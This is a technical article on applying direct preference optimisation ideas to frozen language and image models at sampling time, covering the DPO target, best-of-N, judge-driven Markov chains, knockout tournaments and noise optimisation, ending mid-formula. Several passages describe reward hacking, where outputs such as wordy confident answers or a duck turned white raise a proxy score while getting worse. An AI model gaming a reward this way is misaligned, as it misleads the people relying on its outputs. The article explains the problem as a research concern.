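# Preference optimisation without weight updates: direct preference methods applied to frozen models at sampling time

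## Preference pairs, frozen models and the target of direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on comparisons between outputs. A human or automatic judge marks the better of two outputs for the same prompt, which gives a preference pair with a winner and a loser. Training then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that winners become more probable relative to losers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the method for language models as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model, a network that scores each output, and then uses reinforcement learning to tune the generator to raise that score, whereas DPO skips both steps.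 Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the language models whose developers adopted DPO or a variant. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, report that the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 applied a version for images.

Other methods use a frozen model, meaning a trained model whose weights stay fixed, and apply the comparisons while it generates an output. This helps when the user has no access to the weights, as *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) notes, or when the preference belongs to one person or one request, which may hardly justify a training run. These methods differ considerably in how much of DPO they keep. Judging that requires DPO's full objective, which specifies a distribution over outputs and does not refer to weights.

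### The target distribution

Comparisons are easier to collect than model answers written by experts, but optimisation needs a number to push up. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one. It assumes that each output $y$ for a prompt $c$ has a hidden reward $r(c,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one output to another is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,y_1) - r(c,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

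Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises that to about 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so preference pairs cannot determine absolute rewards. The assumption also excludes some patterns of preference, such as when most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of single rewards can reproduce those choices.

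Simply maximising the reward would be unwise. In practice $r$ is an estimate from a finite set of comparisons, and it is most reliable for outputs like those the judges saw. Far outside that range comes reward hacking: the measured reward rises while the output gets worse by the standard that the reward stands in for. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident answers that earn a high reward without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to exploit a quirk of the reward model. The usual precaution is to charge for distance from the model one started with, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective for each prompt becomes

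$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(c,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when $\pi$ gives high probability to outputs that the reference model almost never produces. $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence, so a larger value keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

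The maximum has a closed form, which was known before DPO. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)\, e^{r(c,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)\, e^{r(c,y)/\beta},$$

where the normalising constant $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(c,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

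Put this into the objective, and the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(c) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. This target distribution is the reference model's distribution reweighted by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. By the same identity, any other distribution, whether it comes from training or from a sampling method, falls short of the best attainable value by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the target.

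A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, and $\beta = 1$.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Target probability | Log-ratio, target to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The products in the fourth column add up to $Z \approx 2.15$, and dividing each product by $Z$ gives the target. The average reward rises from 0.5 under the reference model to about 1.06 under the target, at a KL divergence of about 0.30, so the net value is about 0.77. Always returning C would give the full reward of 2, but with a divergence of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ the net value would be −0.30, which is worse than the 0.5 from leaving the reference model unchanged. Output A has the lowest reward but still keeps more than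 a quarter of the probability, because the reference model produced it so often.

With $\beta = 0.5$ the three probabilities become roughly 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, and the divergence rises to about 1.06. With $\beta = 5$ they are 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, close to their starting values. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off in general terms in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*: a small $\beta$ reduces diversity and encourages reward hacking, while a large one keeps the model safe but limits how much the reward can increase.

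### From the target to the DPO loss

The target is hard to use because $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible output, and there are far too many possible texts or images to enumerate. DPO avoids computing this sum by rearranging the formula to express the reward. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the winner's reward and the loser's. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(c)$, which cancels in the subtraction.

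Each entry in the last column of the table equals the reward minus $\log Z \approx 0.77$, so every entry differs from the true reward by the same amount. This error cancels when two entries are subtracted, so C still exceeds B by $1.23 - 0.23 = 1$, the true difference. For outputs that answer two different prompts, the constants would generally differ and would not cancel.

Now replace $\pi^*$ by the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and look for the weights that make the judges' recorded choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, this gives the DPO loss:

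$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

The tuned model and its reference model together define an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward compatible with the Bradley–Terry model matches some model's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Their analysis of the gradient shows that a training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The weight on this step is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. They found that the language model could degenerate without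 this weight.

A trained network only approximates the target, though. The loss depends on the gap between winner and loser, so training can lower the probability of both outputs if it lowers the loser's by more. Lambert describes this as a common side effect called preference displacement. The lost probability may move to outputs that no judge ever saw. Lambert also cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO. A sampling-time method that misses the target is therefore not necessarily worse than a DPO-trained model.

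### How a frozen model produces an output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The sampler draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each log-probability in the DPO loss is a sum of token log-probabilities and is easy to compute. Temperature, a sampler setting, divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Top-p sampling, another setting, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches $p$ and discards the rest.

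A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, begins with pure random noise and removes it in steps. In training, the developer mixes a clean image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon,$$

with more noise at larger $t$, and the network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. That prediction, divided by $-b_t$, is an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. The score gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and sampling uses it at every step on the way from noise to a finished image.

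Lai and colleagues treat this procedure as the solution of a differential equation, and the type of equation affects how the result can be steered. A deterministic sampler such as DDIM solves an ordinary differential equation, so for a given prompt and settings, the starting noise fully determines the output. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so two runs from the same start produce different images. It may give more varied results but typically needs more steps. It also allows the noise to be altered at every step instead of only at the start. Both kinds permit guidance, an extra term added to the score. In the common classifier-free form, the network predicts once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference by a chosen factor.

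Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, trains such a model on preference pairs. The obstacle is that the probability of a finished image involves every denoising path that could have led to it. The method therefore assigns the reward to whole paths, whose log-ratio is a sum over steps, and then uses Jensen's inequality to bound the loss by an average over single steps chosen at random. It also obtains the intermediate images by adding noise to the winner and the loser, in place of sampling true denoising paths, which Liu and colleagues describe as intractable. What remains is a comparison of prediction errors. Write $e_\theta(x_t)$ for the squared error of the tuned model's noise prediction and $e_{\text{ref}}(x_t)$ for the reference model's. The loss at step $t$ out of $T$ is then

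$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\lambda_t\big[\,(e_\theta(x_t^w) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w)) - (e_\theta(x_t^l) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l))\,\big]\Big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is a positive factor from the noise schedule. It falls when the tuned model denoises winners better than the reference model does, and losers worse. So even with the weights free to move, DPO reaches images only through a bound and an approximation.

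### What remains to search over

DPO searches over a model's weights. When the weights are fixed, a method can search over the inputs and settings used in sampling instead. For a diffusion model, it can vary the initial noise, the noise added at each step of a stochastic sampler, and the guidance term. For a language model, it can reweight the token probabilities before each draw or add text to the context, such as a criticism of an earlier draft. For both kinds of model, it can also change the sampler settings or choose among several candidates.

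The simplest method is to choose among candidates. Best-of-N draws N outputs, rates them all and keeps the one with the highest rating. The reward needs no gradient, so it can be a black box, such as file size or a person's choice. Trustworthy ratings are harder to get, since open-ended requests have no simple verifier, as *REAR* (2026) points out. In the three-output example, best-of-4 returns A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. C has the same probability as in the target, but A loses about half of its target probability to B, and the net value is 0.69, modestly below the target's 0.77.

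The larger difficulty is finding rare outputs. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) observes that the reward plays no part in generation, so a good but improbable output may require a large N. Seeing C at least once with 95 per cent probability takes 29 draws, and an output with a probability of one in a million would take about three million.

How well best-of-N performs depends on the measure used. Earlier theoretical work used expected true reward and judged best-of-N statistically suboptimal and prone to reward hacking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead uses win rate, the share of comparisons that an output wins, and proves that a properly tuned best-of-N is both computationally and statistically optimal under minimal conditions on the two models. Tuning matters because a larger N selects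 more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, and keeping the weights fixed gives no protection if that reward is flawed.

Selection can also start before an output is complete. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) sorts earlier methods for language models by whether they work on whole responses, segments or single tokens. For single tokens, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which multiplies the frozen model's probability for the next token by $\exp(w\,r)$, where $r$ is the reward of the text so far and $w$ sets the strength. This generally doesn't sample from the target distribution, even with $w = 1/\beta$, which makes the rule look like the target formula applied one token at a time. Sampling from the target exactly requires multiplying by the average of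 $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's possible continuations, where $r$ is now the reward of the completed text. The rule uses the reward of the unfinished text to approximate that average.

Each of these controls can produce only some distributions. Suppose, for example, that A, B and C are three tokens. Changing the temperature raises each probability to the same power and renormalises, so A remains at least as probable as B, and B as C, at every setting. The target makes A the least probable, so tuning the temperature on preference pairs cannot produce it.

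If a deterministic sampler starts from noise drawn from a Gaussian reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward of the image which that noise produces, the finished images follow the target distribution exactly. However, it is hard to sample from the reweighted Gaussian. A method that instead optimises a single noise vector produces only one image, so there is no distribution to compare with the target. Reweighting also cannot produce an output to which the frozen model gives zero probability, though the target gives such outputs zero probability too.

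### Three meanings of preference optimisation at sampling time

Applying DPO to a frozen model can literally mean keeping the DPO loss but replacing the weights $\theta$ with another variable. MIRA-DPO, for instance, uses the noise of an image generator. The loss still includes the preference pair, the logistic function and $\beta$. But it was derived for two probability distributions, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so one has to check in each case whether the new variable defines a distribution.

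The term can also mean reusing a reward learned in earlier DPO training. The log-ratio between the tuned model and its reference model can steer the decoding of a third, frozen model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* describes emulated fine-tuning in these terms, along with decoding-time realignment, which imitates DPO-trained models at different values of $\beta$ without a new training run for each. This approach is closely linked to the DPO target, but it saves less training than it seems to, because the tuned model had to be trained first.

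The phrase can also mean using preference pairs with neither the DPO loss nor an implicit reward. The comparison then determines which candidate is kept, which way the noise moves or which draft the model revises. Such a procedure can work with any judge and needs no gradient, but keeping the winner does not by itself set $\beta$ or hold the result near the reference model. A single comparison also shows at most which reward is larger, while the target depends on how much larger it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the difference determines how often the judge picks each side, so a method that uses only comparisons has to estimate it from choices that are partly random.

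## Sampling from the target with comparisons alone

A sampler can draw from DPO's target distribution without a gradient, a numerical reward or any training, using only a judge's choices between pairs of outputs. It starts with one output from the frozen model, draws a second for the same prompt, and keeps whichever the judge prefers. It then draws another, has the judge compare it with the one it kept, and repeats. The judge's choices must be partly random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in reward between the two outputs. If these probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of holding any given output approaches its target probability for β = 1 as the comparisons accumulate.

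### Why the procedure reaches the target

The sequence of kept outputs is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next output depend only on the current one. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) explain in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* that a chain converges to a single stationary distribution, wherever it starts, if it can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods construct a chain whose stationary distribution is the target distribution. A sufficient condition for this is detailed balance, which means that under the target distribution, moves from $x$ to $y$ are as frequent as moves from $y$ to $x$.

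Let $x$ be the current output and $y$ the new one, and leave the prompt out of the notation. The frozen model proposes $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and the judge accepts it with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(x))$, which equals $e^{r(y)}/(e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)})$. The frequency of moves from $x$ to $y$ under the target with β = 1 is therefore

$$\pi^*(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(x)\big) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}.$$

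Swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The two frequencies are equal for every pair, so the target is the stationary distribution.

The judge's choice is a case of Barker's 1965 acceptance rule. In its basic form, the rule accepts $y$ with probability $\pi(y)/(\pi(y)+\pi(x))$, where $\pi$ is the desired distribution, and assumes that proposing $y$ from $x$ is as likely as proposing $x$ from $y$. This assumption fails for a frozen model, which proposes common outputs more often than rare ones. The general form in Sanborn and colleagues corrects for this by dividing each output's desired probability by its probability of being proposed. Dividing $\pi^*$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ leaves $e^{r}/Z$, and $Z$ cancels in the acceptance probability. The judge therefore doesn't need to consider how likely the frozen model was to write either output, because the sampling already accounts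 for it.

In the three-output example, a judge comparing A (reward 0) with C (reward 2) picks C with probability 0.88 and A with 0.12. Under the target, the chain holds A with probability 0.28, the frozen model then proposes C with probability 0.1, and the judge accepts it with probability 0.88, so about 2.5 per cent of all steps go from A to C. About 2.5 per cent also go from C to A (0.34 × 0.6 × 0.12), because the judge strongly favours C but the frozen model proposes A six times as often. The probability of holding C is 0.10 after the initial draw, 0.24 after three comparisons and about 0.33 after ten, against 0.34 in the target.

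### Choosing β by counting votes

With a single vote per comparison, β is 1 on the scale set by the judge's own inconsistency. To get a smaller β, ask for votes in groups of $k$ and discard any group that is not unanimous. Suppose that one vote favours the new output with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. The first unanimous group favours it with probability

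$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k\Delta}} = \sigma(k\Delta).$$

This gives the same choice probabilities as a judge whose rewards are all $k$ times as large, so the chain now samples the target for $\beta = 1/k$.

Voting in completed groups takes many votes when the outputs are close. For β = 0.1 and two equally good outputs, groups of ten require 5,120 votes on average. If voting instead continues until one side leads by $k$, the standard formula for a random walk between two barriers also gives $\sigma(k\Delta)$, and the average for the same pair falls to 100 votes.

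As $k$ grows, the probability that the chain keeps the output with the higher reward approaches 1. In this limit, the chain holds the best of N outputs after N draws, which is the same as best-of-N. A judge who never errs gives the same result with a single vote, and β then has no effect because the votes reveal only the order of the rewards.

The votes must also be independent. A model judge that decodes deterministically gives the same verdict every time it is asked the same question, however slight the difference between the outputs, so extra votes add nothing. The sampler can instead accept the new output with the probability that the judge assigns to preferring it. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a judge of this kind, fine-tuned from a small language model, and sharpens its probabilities by dividing their log-odds by 0.2. The sharpening was meant to simulate more opinionated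 preferences, but in an acceptance rule it would have the same effect as $k = 5$.

### The original version, with people

The idea comes from psychology, where Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, wanted to recover the probability distribution over objects that a person associates with a category. They noticed that a standard model of human choice, the Luce choice rule, has the same form as Barker's rule. A person's repeated choices between a current object and a proposed change to it could therefore serve as the acceptance step of a sampler.

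The researchers first tested this on a distribution they knew. Participants learned to tell fish-farm fish, whose heights followed a Gaussian distribution, from ocean fish, whose heights were uniformly distributed. Four groups learned Gaussians with different means and spreads. In each sampling trial, participants saw two fish, one the current state of a chain and the other a proposal near it, and chose the one more likely to come from the farm. Three chains started at widely separated heights and ran in alternation. Most participants needed about 20 trials per chain before the chains first crossed, and the researchers pooled the remaining 60 trials from each chain.

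The recovered means matched the trained ones well, but the standard deviations tended to be too large. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that perceptual noise, or choices more random than under the Luce rule, may explain this. They model the more random choices by raising each probability to a power γ, which multiplies the log-odds of a choice as $k$ does above. A γ below 1 flattens the recovered distribution. The results come from 40 of the 50 people recruited. Eight of the ten people excluded had chains that never crossed, so the averages describe the cases where the sampler appeared to converge.

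A second experiment used stick-figure animals with nine adjustable dimensions. For the one participant whose results the paper shows, chains for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs settled in different regions, and the average figures resembled the animals. Neither experiment used a frozen model. Proposals were symmetric, so the stationary distribution reflected only the person's category. When a generator makes the proposals, the stationary distribution also includes the generator's own distribution as a factor.

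Later work put a language model in the participant's place. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, found that using the model inside an adaptive sampler recovered its representations more efficiently than directly prompting it. They were studying what the model represents, not trying to improve its answers.

### Markov chains for frozen language models

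QAlign applies the same kind of sampler to answers from a language model. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, take DPO's target as the distribution to sample, but use a numerical reward from a trained reward model. Each step picks a random position in the current answer, keeps the text before it and lets the frozen model rewrite the rest. With $|x|$ and $|y|$ for the lengths of the current and new answers, the acceptance probability is

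$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left(\frac{r(y)-r(x)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|x|}{|y|}\right\}.$$

The frozen model's token probabilities cancel, so the method needs neither weights nor logits and could run through a commercial interface. The length ratio appears because a given position is less likely to be selected in a longer answer. This is a Metropolis–Hastings rule, which always accepts when the acceptance ratio is at least 1. Sanborn and colleagues cite results that Metropolis rules converge faster than Barker's, and an argument that neither is always better. A single vote gives Barker's probability directly, but the Metropolis rule requires the size of the difference.

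A pairwise judge could accept or reject QAlign's proposals, but without the length ratio in QAlign's acceptance rule, the chain would sample the target multiplied by answer length. Drawing the position where regeneration starts from a fixed range removes that factor, provided the chain keeps the current answer whenever the position falls past its end. Comparisons alone would then be enough to sample the target.

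In their main test, Faria and Smith started from Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and compared QAlign with the DPO-trained version of the same model. The reward model was trained on the same preference data as the DPO model. They set β to 0.5, which gave an acceptance rate of about 50 per cent on 128 training problems. Every method generated 1,024 answers per question. All except best-of-N then combined them by majority vote or, for the open-ended task, chose the answer most similar to the rest.

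| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, frozen model | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote, frozen model | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| QAlign, frozen model | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| Majority vote, DPO model | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

Faria and Smith conclude that QAlign outperforms DPO. Its average score is higher, but the DPO model is slightly ahead on three of the five benchmarks, and most of the difference in averages comes from TruthfulQA. Without it, the averages are 70.9 and 70.7. A more cautious reading is that sampling from the target roughly matched training towards it, but required a thousand answers per question. The scores come from votes over many answers, so they don't measure the quality of a single draw from the target.

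As the number of answers, N, grows, QAlign approximates a fixed target more closely, while best-of-N moves towards ever higher measured reward. Faria and Smith express this as an effective β that falls with N. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, their formula gives a β of about 0.52 for 32 answers and 0.32 for 1,024. This β matches the most likely reward but not the spread of rewards, so best-of-N only roughly samples from the target at that β. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics with up to 4,096 answers, best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a while before its error rate began to rise.

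*MEMETRON* (Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2025), another search method for frozen language models, uses a similar acceptance rule, but to find the answer with the highest reward. It prompts the model to improve its current answer, samples several revisions and keeps the one that PairRM, a model trained to compare answers, scores highest. A worse answer can still replace the current one, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The method does not keep the result near the frozen model's distribution, because the revision prompt changes which answers the model proposes and the acceptance rule does not correct for this. The paper's comparison between generations of answers also relies on PairRM scores, so it cannot distinguish real improvement from reward hacking.

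### When good outputs are rare

The proof guarantees that the chain eventually reaches the right distribution, but it doesn't bound how long that takes. Suppose a good output has a probability of one in a million under the frozen model, and its reward raises that to one half under the target. If each proposal is a fresh draw from the model, the output takes about a million comparisons to appear. The chain then stays there for about another million, because the judge almost never accepts anything else. A run of a few thousand comparisons would probably miss the output and could still look stable.

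Smaller changes can help. Rewriting only the end of an answer preserves a good beginning, and Faria and Smith estimate that it halves the tokens generated per answer. However, successive answers then resemble each other, and an early mistake remains until the randomly chosen starting point for a rewrite falls before it. The steps must also run one after another, whereas best-of-N can generate all its candidates at once. Slow sampling is a bigger problem with human judges. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) criticises the original method because each binary choice yields little information and local proposals explore slowly, and those experiments involved far simpler objects than a page of text.

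### When the judge does not fit the model

The method requires random errors of the Bradley–Terry kind, but systematic errors change the distribution the chain samples from. The judge in *Preference learning made easy* reached 68.8 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons. That figure alone does not show whether its errors were random or systematic, since even a perfect model of inconsistent people would miss some of their choices.

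*Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) notes that model judges are often sensitive to the order of the two texts. If the current output always comes first and the judge favours the first position, the chain moves less often and samples a sharper distribution. Suppose the bias adds 1 to the log-odds of the first text. In the A–C comparison, the acceptance probabilities become 0.73 for C and 0.05 for A, a ratio of about 15, compared with about 7 for an unbiased judge. A very strong bias would push the ratio towards its value for β = 0.5, but the chain would hardly move. A bias towards the second text has the opposite effect, bringing the distribution closer to the frozen model's. Sanborn and Griffiths randomised the sides, which treats the two outputs equally but does not restore the original probabilities. With the same bias, C would win 84 per cent of votes instead of 88.

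Intransitive judges, whose preferences form a cycle that no reward can reproduce, are harder to repair. *ELSPR* (2025) reports significant intransitivity even in GPT-4, which has since been superseded, and only limited improvement from six alternative prompt templates. The scale of the problem depends on the measure. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that simply counting violations treats a near-tie in the wrong direction like a complete reversal, and proposes a graded measure as well. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for more than one underlying ranking. Cycles can arise even when each annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank three outputs as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

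The chain still converges with such a judge, but to a distribution that does not match the judge's choices. If only the A–C preference in the running example is reversed, so that A beats C with probability 0.88, the stationary probabilities of A, B and C become 0.47, 0.46 and 0.06. Any reward that produces this distribution must place B above C, yet the judge still picks C over B 73 per cent of the time.

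Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, analyse a related chain. It draws the next output from the frozen model's distribution reweighted by $\exp(U(x,y))$, where $U$ can be the log-odds that the judge prefers $y$ to $x$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one step gives the target exactly, because the current output's reward cancels. However, sampling this step is as hard as sampling the target itself, and it requires the numerical value of $U$. The paper is useful mainly for its proofs about intransitivity, which it measures by adding the log-odds around a cycle of three outputs. This sum is zero for a Bradley–Terry judge and 4 in the altered example. When the largest such sum is small, the chain stays close to a reward-based target and converges quickly. A simulation with 20 outputs agreed with the predicted deviation, but neither the theory nor that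 simulation measures how large these sums are for real judges.

### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament uses the same judge and frozen model but does not sample exactly from the target. The model generates N candidates, the judge compares them in random pairs, and only winners advance. This takes N − 1 matches in about $\log_2 N$ rounds, and all matches in a round can run in parallel. In the running example, with one Bradley–Terry vote per match, the tournament returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.33, 0.42 and 0.24 for four candidates, and 0.21, 0.44 and 0.35 for eight. Both results are fairly close to the target, but adding candidates keeps shifting probability towards C. N therefore controls the strength of the preference without corresponding to a fixed β.

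For questions with a correct answer, that concentration is welcome. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, assume that the model produces a correct answer with probability at least $p_{\text{gen}} > 0$ and that the judge picks the correct answer over any incorrect one with probability at least $p_{\text{comp}} > 0.5$. With K votes per match, they prove

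$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-p_{\text{gen}})^N + \lceil\log_2 N\rceil\, e^{-2K(p_{\text{comp}}-0.5)^2}.$$

The first term covers the chance that no candidate is correct, and the second the chance that a correct one is eliminated. For $p_{\text{gen}} = 0.1$, $p_{\text{comp}} = 0.6$ and a failure rate of at most 5 per cent, their sufficient condition requires 37 candidates and 275 votes per match, or 9,900 votes in all. They also prove that increasing N with K fixed is enough.

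In practice, much smaller numbers helped. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 improved from 45 to 55 per cent as N rose to 64, with four votes per match. A knockout among eight candidates beat a majority vote over 64, using about 40 model calls instead of 64. Where the method works depends largely on whether the assumption about the judge holds. When Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the judge seemed better than chance and the model was sometimes but not always right, accuracy rose from 55 to 80 per cent. They expect smaller gains on questions that depend on knowledge the model lacks, because comparing two wrong arguments doesn't provide the missing facts.

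In a knockout, a single systematic error can eliminate the best candidate. Chen and colleagues also tested a league, which selects the candidate with the highest average win rate against several opponents and can tolerate some bad match-ups. Its overall accuracy was similar to the knockout's. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) shows that a knockout finds a nearly best item with a number of comparisons proportional to the number of items, which is optimal up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a form of transitivity. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) lists a further condition, which limits how sharply preferences can change along a ranking. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, but one with cyclic preferences violates transitivity.

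A judge can sometimes select better outputs by scoring each one separately than by comparing them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested knockout tournaments, which need 15 comparisons for 16 proofs, and all-pairs tournaments, which need 120. Both selected better proofs than the average candidate, but a grader that scored each proof separately, with detailed context, did better at every number of candidates tested.

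## How DNO and Demon steer noise with rewards that have no gradient

A chain of comparisons between finished outputs is slow to find a good output that the frozen model rarely produces. With a diffusion model, a search can instead adjust the noise gradually to produce images with a higher reward. Following the reward's gradient is the quickest way, but many rewards have no usable gradient, so the methods in this section use ratings or comparisons of trial images.

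### Why the gradient is missing

Write $M(z)$ for the image that the frozen sampler produces from noise $z$. The sampler is a long sequence of differentiable operations, so software can compute $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the noise. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_z\, r(M(z)) = J^\top \nabla_x r(x), \qquad x = M(z).$$

The second factor, the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, may be missing, as it is when the reward is based on file size after JPEG compression. JPEG rounds its description of an image to a limited set of values, so a tiny change in the image usually leaves the file size unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient ascent makes no progress.

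A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, has gradients, but a company's programming interface (API) to one returns only the answer. A person choosing between images has no formula to differentiate. Among these black-box rewards, a compression program gives an exact number every time, whereas people and vision-language models may judge more reliably when they only have to choose between images.

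### DNO and its penalty on implausible noise

Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, studied in detail, starts from ordinary Gaussian noise and solves

$$\max_z\; r(M(z)).$$

Here $z$ contains the starting noise and the fresh noise that a stochastic sampler adds at each of its 50 steps. For the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 at its usual resolution, $z$ holds more than 800,000 numbers. Earlier work mostly optimised the starting noise alone. Optimising the later noise as well cannot lower the best attainable reward, because a deterministic sampler corresponds to one particular choice of that noise. It also made the search faster in two tests.

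When the gradient exists, Tang and colleagues prove that each sufficiently small step raises the average reward, provided the reward varies smoothly with the noise. The theorem does not limit how far the images move from the frozen model's distribution, and the objective contains no β. In their example of this drift, they prompted the model for a "black duck" and used brightness, the average pixel value, as the reward, and the duck was white after 50 gradient steps.

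They trace this form of reward hacking to noise vectors that the Gaussian would almost never produce. Penalising low probability density wouldn't help. The density is highest at the all-zero vector, but a random vector with $n$ entries nearly always has a length close to $\sqrt{n}$, and all-zero noise gave an image with nothing recognisable in it. DNO therefore checks statistics that typical noise should satisfy. It cuts the vector into $m$ short pieces of length $k$, usually 2, and measures how far their mean lies from zero ($M_1$) and their covariance from the identity matrix ($M_2$). Standard inequalities bound the probability of deviations this large. For the mean, the bound is

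$$p_1 = \min\{1,\; 2e^{-mM_1^2/(2k)}\},$$

and a similar formula gives $p_2$ for the covariance. The regularised objective is

$$\max_z\; r(M(z)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[\log p_1(M_1(\Pi z)) + \log p_2(M_2(\Pi z))\big],$$

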